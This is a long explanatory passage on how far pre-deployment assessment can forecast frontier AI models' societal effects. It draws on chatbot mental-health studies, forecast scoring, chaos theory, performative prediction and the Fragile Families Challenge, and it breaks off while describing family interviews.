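# How far pre-deployment assessment can forecast the societal effects of frontier models

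## What pre-deployment assessments try to foresee, and what a limit on prediction is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the term covers the leading models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Before releasing a frontier model, the company's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, study what it can do and what effects its release may have. This is called pre-deployment assessment.

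Much of pre-deployment assessment consists of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes the common designs. Evaluators may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. They may test for a skill whose absence now holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. Or they may ask novices to work through a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps. Developers judge the results against thresholds they set in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms because of its capabilities. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards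 and is for a small number of trusted partners.

Behavioural tests measure how a model tends to behave when people talk to it. Anthropic's standard set covers requests that touch on its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. An impact assessment goes further and estimates the model's societal effects, which are the changes in populations or institutions that will follow once people have the model, for instance in employment, voting or mental health.

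Researchers broadly accept that risk assessment should include estimates of societal effects. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025, counts forecasting the societal impacts of AI among the most central goals of risk assessment. It also calls the task very challenging and notes that AI developers seldom use the structured risk analysis that is routine in nuclear safety and aviation. By mid-2026, academic studies, companies' usage reports and incident records had begun to form a body of work on downstream impact, but it was still small for the size of the task. Most methods for forecasting advanced AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), predict when a model will first demonstrate some ability, and fewer predict deployment or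 social change.

### From a model to a society

Several steps separate a test result from a societal effect. A model produces outputs, a person uses them, that use changes how an institution works, and many such changes alter a society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers along roughly this path: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer adds context that an evaluator needs to tell whether a capability will do harm. Most of the existing evaluations the paper collected were in the capability layer.

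A chatbot that people turn to for emotional support illustrates what each link adds. At the link from model to output, the developer needs to know how the model replies to a given message. Tests measure this link best, because the developer can write the messages, run them repeatedly and grade the replies. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, graded by language models. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standard 92% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The previous version scored 27%, and on emotional reliance the score rose from 50% to 97%, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. These gains are large, but it is less clear how far they extend beyond the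 test conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies here.

Forecasting how people will use a chatbot's output requires knowing who will come to it, in what state, and how often. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people active in a given week, or 70,000 in every hundred million, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company could study these people because they were already using the product. Assessors can't learn from a set of test prompts how many such users there will be.

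Finding out how that use affects people requires a comparison. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week study in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness. But participants chose how much to use it, so something else in their lives may have driven both the use and the loneliness.

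The answer also depends on what people would otherwise have done. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a human peer. To predict whether a chatbot will reduce or increase loneliness, a forecaster therefore has to predict which of these activities it will replace.

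A model's effects also depend on the choices institutions make. A clinic might offer the chatbot to patients on its waiting list, or might cut counselling hours because the chatbot exists, and the same model giving the same replies would then have opposite effects on care. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) draws on research which holds that nobody can understand a model's behaviour apart from the institution that deploys it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises current evaluation for largely overlooking how people adapt to, misuse or over-rely on a system in a particular setting.

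The unknown effects on a society include effects on people who never use the chatbot. For example, someone who confides in a chatbot may call a friend less often, a spillover that statisticians call interference. Some effects appear only at large scale, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and some are too small to detect in one user but matter across a population. On emotional support, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, treats dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups, but finds that their causal effect on whole populations has not yet been measured.

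### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of how well a forecast predicts such outcomes is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the forecast accounts for. To compute it, one divides the sum of the forecast's squared errors by the sum that would result from guessing the average for everyone, then subtracts the result from 1. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

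Suppose that four people use a support chatbot for a month and end it with loneliness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Guessing the average, 2.5, for everyone gives squared errors that total 5. A complex model predicts 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5, which gives squared errors that total 0.75 and an R² of 1 − 0.75/5 = 0.85. Much of that R² can be reached without the model. If the same people scored 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 3 a month earlier, using those scores as the predictions gives squared errors that total 1.5 and an R² of 0.70.

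The repeated score is a baseline, a simple forecast against which to compare others. Skill is the gain over the baseline, here 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) take this idea from weather forecasting, where a model has to beat the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Their paper, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, covers 484 outcomes for teenagers and their families and shows that measured skill depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Their best procedure predicted the height of 15-year-olds with an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a baseline that used only the child's sex, an apparent skill of 0.29. Adding height at age 9 to the baseline raised its R² to 0.62 as well, which reduced the skill to zero.

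The choice of measure matters as much. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) used one set of Twitter posts and one model to predict how far each post would spread, and varied only the design of the test. A researcher who asked whether a post would pass some threshold of popularity, and scored the answers on part of the data, could correctly call the predictions extremely accurate. Another who asked for the actual size of the spread, and computed R² on all the data, would correctly find 60% of the variation unexplained. The paper recommends that researchers agree on the task and the measure beforehand, register predictions publicly, report several measures, and use the final test data only once. The 92% for GPT-5 also depends on the design of its test, since it is a score on a chosen set of hard conversations with the older model as the baseline. Forecasting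 anyone's mental health from that score would require further evidence about use.

### Ceilings and plateaus

Forecasts may score low because the forecasters lack good methods or because the information they hold does not determine the outcome. Hofman and colleagues imagine the two extremes as a "skill world", in which success follows almost entirely from some stable quality of a person or product, and a "luck world", in which even a perfect forecaster would do no better than guessing the average.

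Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard piece of algebra to separate the two causes. Write X for the information available, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the forecast. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)] + E[(E[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2]$$

The first part, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. Any method must give all these people the same forecast. The second part, the reducible error, measures how far the forecast is from the true average of each such group. Better methods or more training cases can shrink it.

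The predictive ceiling is the R² that an ideal forecast would achieve from the given information. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) expresses the limit in this form. If 60% of all variation lies among people who look identical in the data, the ceiling is 0.40. If the best forecast so far scores 0.25, that is the performance plateau, and better methods could gain up to the remaining 0.15.

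Researchers can observe where predictive accuracy stops improving, but they have to guess at the ceiling, the best accuracy the data allow. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict outcomes in teenagers' lives, hundreds of researchers tried different methods on the same data and all did poorly. That makes a low ceiling for those data plausible but not certain, and it is little evidence about other data. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that error is irreducible only relative to a set of information, that new measurements may remove it, and that nobody can know when all the removable error is gone. Lundberg and colleagues would agree that the ceiling changes with the information, since they treat predicting from different information as a different task.

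An assessment before release, though, can use only the information available by then. Lundberg and colleagues describe a boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 but who reported 1.75, because that term he had moved his online schooling to the basement and played video games there. He moved after the last measurement, so no survey up to that point could have recorded it. Similarly, assessors cannot observe a rival's product launch or a new law that comes after a model's release, although they can list such events as possibilities and assign probabilities to them.

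### One person or many, before the start or after it

Forecasts of an aggregate outcome, meaning a total, rate or average over many people, can be good even when there is a low ceiling on how well individual outcomes can be predicted. Martin and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which the model explained about a third of the variation in how far single posts spread (R² of 0.34), while predicted and actual sizes agreed almost perfectly on average (0.98). Independent errors cancel in an average. If a forecast of each user's loneliness is typically off by one point, and the errors are independent and lean neither way, the forecast of the average over 10,000 users is typically off by a hundredth of a point. The errors don't cancel this way when one cause affects everyone together, as an update to the chatbot would, or when people copy each other. The best-known study of copying is Music Lab,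 an experiment that let the same songs compete in separate online markets.

Predictions also differ in when they are made. An ex ante prediction uses only information from before a process starts. A mid-course prediction, which the literature calls "peeking", also uses information from the first part of the process. Martin and colleagues give the example of a film's total earnings, which are much easier to predict after the opening weekend. Such a forecast works largely because of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success regardless of merit, so it doesn't help a studio decide what film to make. Hofman and colleagues add that peeking changes the question from why something succeeds to which successes will continue. A pre-deployment assessment is ex ante by definition. If a company monitors the first month of use and then correctly predicts the sixth, this doesn't show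 that its pre-release tests can forecast a model's effects.

### What the limits could mean for AI

Researchers who study social prediction have mostly tried to forecast how people's lives turn out, which songs become popular and how widely posts spread. There are three plausible answers to how far their findings limit the assessment of frontier models.

One view is that the limits of social forecasting apply in full to pre-deployment assessment. Every societal effect of a model depends on people's choices and institutions' responses, which forecasters predict badly, and errors build up from one step to the next. If an assessor had an 80% chance of being right at each of four steps, and the chances were independent, they would get all four right only 41% of the time.

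Another answer is that the limits apply to some links between a model and its societal effects but not to others. A developer can repeat a test of outputs as often as it likes, and an average over millions of users may be stable even when a single user's outcome is not. On this view, assessors need to find out which effects resemble averages of independent cases and which resemble hit songs, whose success depends partly on listeners influencing one another.

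The limits on prediction matter less when a release decision can rest on what a model is able to do. If a model cannot help a novice through the steps of building a weapon, the developer does not need to predict how many novices would try. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum describes rely on this reasoning. They still require a forecast, because experts have to judge which missing skill keeps attackers from succeeding. This approach suits harms that require a rare and dangerous ability, but it is less suited to harms such as loneliness. The ability to hold a warm and attentive conversation may comfort one user and make another dependent, and a capability evaluation would give the model the same score in both cases.

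## Theory: chaos, feedback and forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can fail even with good methods and plenty of data. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they make the forecast useless. Societies are also hard to forecast because people respond to one another, change their habits and react to forecasts about themselves.

### Sensitive dependence on initial conditions

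A chaotic system involves no chance, yet two nearly identical starting states lead to very different futures. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) found this behaviour in three equations for a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. When he solved them by computer, the fluid's circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a cycle. He also argued that, with some exceptions, if a system stays within bounds and never repeats itself, a small change in its present state eventually makes a large difference. Since nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast its exact state in the very distant future.

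The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how quickly such errors grow. An error that starts at size δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful up to the horizon

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The right value of Δ depends on what the forecast is for. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, imagine farmers who need weather forecasts with 80% accuracy. If forecasts are that accurate only up to 10 days ahead, monthly forecasts are no use to them. Better measurement brings limited gains because of the logarithm in the formula. Each tenfold cut in the initial error extends the useful forecast by the same amount of time.

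The logistic map shows how errors grow. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Biologists use rules of this form as simple models of a population, with x as the population's share of its maximum size. If we write x as sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The error in x therefore also doubles at each step on average, which means that λ = ln 2.

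Suppose someone measures the starting value to within one part in a million. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so after about 20 steps the error is as large as the whole range and the forecast is useless. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps. Forecasting 100 steps ahead would require knowing the starting value to about 30 decimal places.

### How far ahead weather can be forecast

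Lorenz wrote that the forecast horizon for real weather could be "a few days or a few centuries." The usual figure is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think that the limit might be absolute. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so measuring at ever finer scales adds less and less time to the forecast horizon. If halving the size of the smallest detectable feature added four days, and each further halving added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. It is more severe than the chaos of the logistic map, where a precise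 enough measurement can extend the horizon as far as one likes.

Later estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study in which cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Machine-learning weather models offer a new way to test the limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Adjustments about as small as ordinary measurement errors cut the error at ten days by 86%. In 61 of the forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

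Forecasters cannot use this method, because it requires data on the weather they are trying to predict. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from more accurate starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments were evidently compensating for GraphCast's flaws. The result suggests that large weather patterns may be predictable more than two weeks ahead, but it doesn't establish a new limit.

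Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) help explain why such models forecast so well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, they found that machine-learning weather models lack the real butterfly effect, and argue that this is because the training data leave out small, fast processes. The models learn the average influence of these processes without the rapid errors that come with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version with 1-hour steps, whose training data had finer detail in time, did so for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, which compounds its own errors and may account for part of the drop.

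Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 models that differed only in their training data. The models trained on the system in full detail reproduced its behavior more closely, including the butterfly effect, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. So a forecaster who cares about broad patterns can sometimes do better by ignoring the details.

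### Weather and climate

Chaos limits forecasts of a system's path, but the system's long-run statistics may still be predictable. In the logistic map, from almost any starting value, x spends a third of its steps below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Two runs that start a millionth apart are unrelated after a few dozen steps, but over 10,000 steps these proportions will be nearly the same in both. Similarly, anyone can forecast that Paris will be warmer in July than in January ten years from now, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day that year.

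These proportions hold only while the rule stays the same. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.83, x soon settles into a repeating cycle of three values. Someone who had only tallied past values of x, even a million of them, could not have foreseen this.

Climate scientists face a similar problem. In *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain that climate projection, unlike weather forecasting, estimates how the statistics of the weather will change under new conditions, such as higher levels of greenhouse gases, and that many of these conditions have never been observed. They judge that a model can't learn these responses from past observations alone. Even in forecasts a few days ahead, machine-learning models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. Beucler and colleagues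 therefore want AI climate models to represent outside influences explicitly, so that users can vary each one separately, and want researchers to test the models under conditions unlike those of their training.

Most questions about the societal effects of a new AI model resemble questions about climate. To assess whether a model will raise unemployment, an assessor needs to forecast how a rate will shift, not which people will lose their jobs. Chaos alone would not make this impossible. But a new model also changes the conditions, like the change from 4 to 3.83, and past statistics may be a poor guide to what follows. Climate scientists can fall back on the laws of physics, which still hold in a warmer world, but social scientists have no equally reliable laws for predicting how employers will behave when software can do work that it could not do before.

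### Is society chaotic?

Calculating a Lyapunov horizon for a society would require a way to measure its present state, and either equations for how it changes or a long record of it under stable rules. Social scientists haven't agreed on the equations or on which variables make up the state, so claims that society is chaotic are mostly analogies. An erratic record doesn't by itself show chaos, because random events, unmeasured causes and changing rules can also produce one.

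Epidemics are a promising source of direct evidence, because the basic rules of infection are fairly simple and health agencies count cases. But epidemic forecasts can be badly wrong even without chaos. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection, but if the true figure is 1.6, it leads to about 110. This small error in the rate of spread nearly doubles the outcome, even though the growth is regular and an error in the initial number of cases would change the outcome only in proportion. The same arithmetic applies to an AI product that spreads by word of mouth.

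People also change their behaviour during an epidemic. Salganik and Narayanan (2024), in *Limits to prediction*, note that influenza models based on pre-2020 data may need adjusting because covid-19 profoundly altered how people respond to epidemics. This is evidence that the rules change, which is a different problem from tiny errors growing under fixed rules.

Lorenz described another test, which needs no equations. If the atmosphere was twice in states that instruments could not tell apart, and different weather followed each time, no forecasting method that relied on those instruments could have been right both times. This is a case of irreducible error, and Lorenz noted that the argument holds whether or not the system is deterministic. There are few pairs of states this similar in the history of whole societies, but researchers can create them on a small scale, as they did in the Music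 Lab experiment.

Evolution, adaptation and innovation may be greater obstacles to forecasting than chaos. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, calls chaos "a fairly mild challenge" beside them in its account of a 2016 workshop on the limits of prediction. The institute also describes forecasts of technology even five to ten years ahead as often little more than guesswork.

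### Other mechanisms that limit prediction

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew up a broader list of six mechanisms that may limit prediction, for a course they taught at Princeton. They expect all six to persist even with better data, algorithms and hardware: sensitive dependence on initial conditions, cumulative advantage, strategic behaviour, unobserved inputs, too few cases to learn from, and distribution shift. Experimenters have measured cumulative advantage directly, and it may affect which AI products become popular. Salganik and Narayanan had hoped to measure how much error is irreducible but did not succeed, so their list suggests where limits may come from but not how large they are.

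Strategic behaviour makes outcomes hard to predict because people act on what they can predict. If investors foresee a rise in a share price, they buy at once and the price rises early. If a country foresees a war, it may act to avoid it. Misuse of AI models is hard to predict for the same reason. A test before release can show how well a model's safeguards resist the attacks testers tried, but attackers will look for others. Rival companies also respond to a release, perhaps by cutting prices or bringing forward their own models.

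Some outcomes depend on facts that are missing from the data. Salganik and Narayanan give the example of eviction, which depends partly on how aggressive a landlord is. Predictions of eviction based on detailed data about tenants but none about landlords will be poor. Similarly, a detailed record of workers' tasks omits whether their managers plan to cut staff once a new model is available. Missing inputs limit how accurate a forecast can be, though surveying managers might raise that limit.

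Salganik and Narayanan call the shortage of cases "the 8 billion problem", because even data on everyone alive might be too little to learn a sufficiently complex pattern. How serious this is for AI depends on the outcome being forecast. A company studying which users become dependent on a chatbot may have millions of users to study. A government studying how frontier models affect its labour market has only a few major releases to compare, each in different economic conditions, and other countries' experience may not apply. The best forecast may then fall well below the predictive ceiling, and more research effort cannot increase the number of cases.

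Distribution shift is a change in the relationship between what forecasters can observe and what they want to predict. It affects almost any forecast about people, but a new frontier model makes the problem worse because its release can itself cause the shift. Data on how people used the previous model describe their behaviour with a less capable model. If the new model can finish a task that the old one could only help with, employers who gave workers the old model as a tool may replace those workers with the new one.

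*Limits to prediction* (Narayanan and Salganik, 2020) included two more possibilities in an earlier version of the list. One is shocks, such as accidents, which may be impossible to measure in advance. The other is a badly chosen target. A student's result on a short mathematics test is hard to predict partly because the test is a noisy measure of ability, and measures of an outcome such as "trust in institutions" are noisy too.

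Distribution shift and the shortage of cases are probably the most serious of these mechanisms when forecasting a new AI model's effects on a whole society, since more data about the past does little to solve either. They matter less for tests of the model's outputs. Salganik and Narayanan contrast their hard cases with telling cats from dogs in photographs, a task with no future events, no strategic opponents and plenty of examples, where the picture contains all the necessary information. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply contains dangerous instructions is more like sorting those photographs than forecasting unemployment. Predicting what the chatbot will write once millions of people are using it is harder, because some of them will try to defeat its safeguards.

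### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts they are likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning about a dangerous road makes drivers more careful. Computer scientists call such forecasts performative predictions.

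Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate over forecasts that change their own outcome to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can make them wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster who allows for the reaction can still publish a forecast that comes true.

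Suppose a developer publishes a probability p that its new model will contribute to some harm, such as a wave of fraud. Banks and users take more precautions the higher the published risk, so the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5p. If the developer publishes nothing and nobody takes precautions, the probability is 0.6. But if it publishes 0.6, the probability falls to 0.3 and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.3 doesn't work either, because people then take fewer precautions and the probability rises to 0.45.

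A forecast is correct only if the published probability p equals the risk that results from publishing it, 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. The developer could find this value by trial and error if it faced the same situation many times. If it started at 0.6 and then always published the risk that its last forecast had led to, it would publish 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. If people reacted more strongly, so that each extra point of published risk cut the true risk by more than a point, each forecast would overshoot the correct value by more than the last, although a correct forecast would still exist.

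The 1954 argument is more general than this example. On a graph of the true probability against the published one, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, where the published probability is 0, and ends on or below it, where the published probability is 1. If people's reaction changes smoothly with the published probability, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point will be accurate.

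A small change in a forecast can cause a large change in how people react. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below some threshold. The true chance then jumps at the threshold, so possibly no single forecast will come true. A forecaster who chooses at random between a value just below the threshold and one just above it can still be right on average.

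In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave the subject a general mathematical form, in which each forecasting rule produces its own set of outcomes. They distinguished stable rules from optimal ones. A stable rule has the smallest error of any rule on the outcomes it produces, so a forecaster who looks only at those outcomes has no reason to change it. An optimal rule has the smallest error when each rule is judged on the outcomes it would produce. In the fraud example, with error measured as the squared difference, the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal forecast is 0.425. Their expected errors are 0.240 and 0.239, so the distinction matters little there, but it matters a great deal in other cases.

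### What the theorems guarantee

Perdomo's 2025 paper shows how to find forecasts that stay calibrated even when people react to them. Calibration means, for example, that about 40% of the events given a 40% chance happen. The forecaster publishes a prediction, observes the outcome, adjusts the forecasting rule and repeats. The forecaster then keeps every rule used and picks one at random for each new case. The method works even if people's reactions change abruptly at a threshold, and it can ensure calibration within many subgroups as well as overall.

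The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed outcomes. For the simplest kind of calibration, in which the average forecast matches the average outcome, one of the paper's algorithms guarantees with 95% confidence that the gap will be at most about 0.08 after 10,000 outcomes. After 100 outcomes the limit is 0.79, which is almost no guarantee for a probability. The method may do better in practice, but it suits a hospital predicting the health of thousands of patients much better than a developer predicting the effect of a single release on a country.

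The theorem also assumes that the way people react to a given forecast stays the same, and that each person's outcome depends only on their own characteristics and the forecast made for them. The second assumption rules out interference between people, so it would fail if, for example, warning some users about an AI-assisted fraud led the criminals to target others instead.

Even when the guarantee holds, a calibrated forecast may not be informative. If 40% of users will become victims of fraud, a forecast that gives every user a 40% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its R² is zero because it doesn't separate future victims from everyone else. Calibration doesn't require a forecast to be sharp, which would mean giving high probabilities to the people who will become victims and low ones to the rest.

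Perdomo proves that the problem can be worse when forecasts are performative. In his example, people's reaction to a forecast makes the true probability one percentage point closer to 50% than the published one. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a value just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time, the forecast explains none of the variation, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the expected squared error would be 0.01. Publishing 100% would give the same small error by making the event almost certain, so the forecaster can achieve high accuracy by choosing which outcome to bring about.

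The most accurate forecast of a harm may not be the one that best prevents it. In the fraud example, a developer that cared only about preventing fraud would publish a probability of 1. People would take every precaution, the true probability would fall to 0.1, and the forecast would be wrong nine times out of ten. After a few such warnings, people would probably start ignoring them, and publishing a high probability would no longer lower the true risk as it did before.

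A pre-deployment assessment can change the outcome it forecasts even when the developer keeps it private, because the developer acts on it. If assessors warn of a serious risk and the company adds safeguards, the harm may never appear, and it will be hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was wrong or the safeguards worked. Assessors can address this by making a separate forecast for each course of action, such as a 60% chance of harm without a certain safeguard and 30% with it. The developer can then use the forecasts to decide without making them false. But it will observe the outcome of only the option it chooses, so it can never check the other forecast directly.

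## Prediction challenges: how well individual lives can be forecast

Theory can explain why forecasts about people might fail, but the best evidence of how badly they fail for individual lives comes from prediction challenges. An organiser gives many research teams the same data, asks them to predict the same outcomes, and scores the predictions on people whose outcomes the teams have not seen. If every team does badly, the problem more likely lies in the data or the outcomes themselves than in any one team's work.

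### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which drew on a survey of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. In later rounds they also visited homes, tested the children and questioned teachers. Participants in the Challenge received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

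Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade average; the child's grit (passion and perseverance); whether the household had been evicted; whether it had faced material hardship, such as being unable to afford food or a doctor; whether the child's main carer had lost a job; and whether that carer had taken part in job training. Participants saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and used them to build models that predicted the rest. This made the task easier than a true forecast at age 9, because the teams could learn from how other children in the same cohort had turned out.

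None of the 160 teams that made valid submissions predicted any outcome accurately. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for grit, eviction, job loss and job training. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average grade for every child. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

The organisers also tested a simple benchmark that used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, predicted only slightly better than this benchmark, and many other submissions did worse.

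The teams' predictions were also surprisingly alike. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Most teams made their largest errors on the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from the average. Combining the submissions helped little because averaging cancels errors only when they differ.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare across the three yes-or-no outcomes because some were much rarer than others. In the training data, 23% of carers had taken part in job training and 21% had lost a job, but only 6% of households had faced eviction. A model that predicted no evictions would be right for 94% of households but would miss every eviction.

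Sara McLanahan, who had led the survey since the 1990s, gave Princeton's school of public affairs two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Hundreds of other outcomes

The organisers had not chosen the six outcomes for how predictable they were, so other outcomes in the survey might have been much easier to predict. To check, Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same families' earlier answers. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, ranging from simple regressions to neural networks. They picked the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another, because the top score among thousands of models is usually partly due to luck.

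The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The automated procedure performed about as well as the winners of the Fragile Families Challenge on the five outcomes that both studies predicted, so the poor results were not due to an unusually weak procedure.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each model with a benchmark that used only the single most informative variable. The median skill was 0.01, so thousands of attempts at a better model typically gained almost nothing. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. Some of the exceptions to the low R² were:

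| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Number of the carer's other children at home | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly. A family with a high income when the child is 9 will usually have one six years later, and a heavy child will often be a heavy teenager. This persistence probably explains much of the accuracy, although complex models can sometimes add more, as they did for the number of children at home. Persistence is of little help in judging what a new AI model will change.

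Other patterns were weaker. Outcomes about parents alone had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone. Outcomes that combined several survey answers into a scale had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes, probably because combining answers cancels out some of the noise in each one.

The results come from forecasts made six years ahead with data from one American survey, and Cantrell and colleagues expect shorter-range forecasts to be more accurate. But their models were trained and tested on the same cohort at the same age, which avoided the distribution shift that real forecasts face.

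### What the survey missed

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the final version of their study, draws on 114 interviews with 73 people. The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

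Some families described events that came after the last survey used for prediction. Bella, for example, had a happy childhood with two working parents. Then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06, but her actual average was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*).

Other families mentioned facts that the survey could have recorded but did not. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents let the family use their address so she could attend a better school. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

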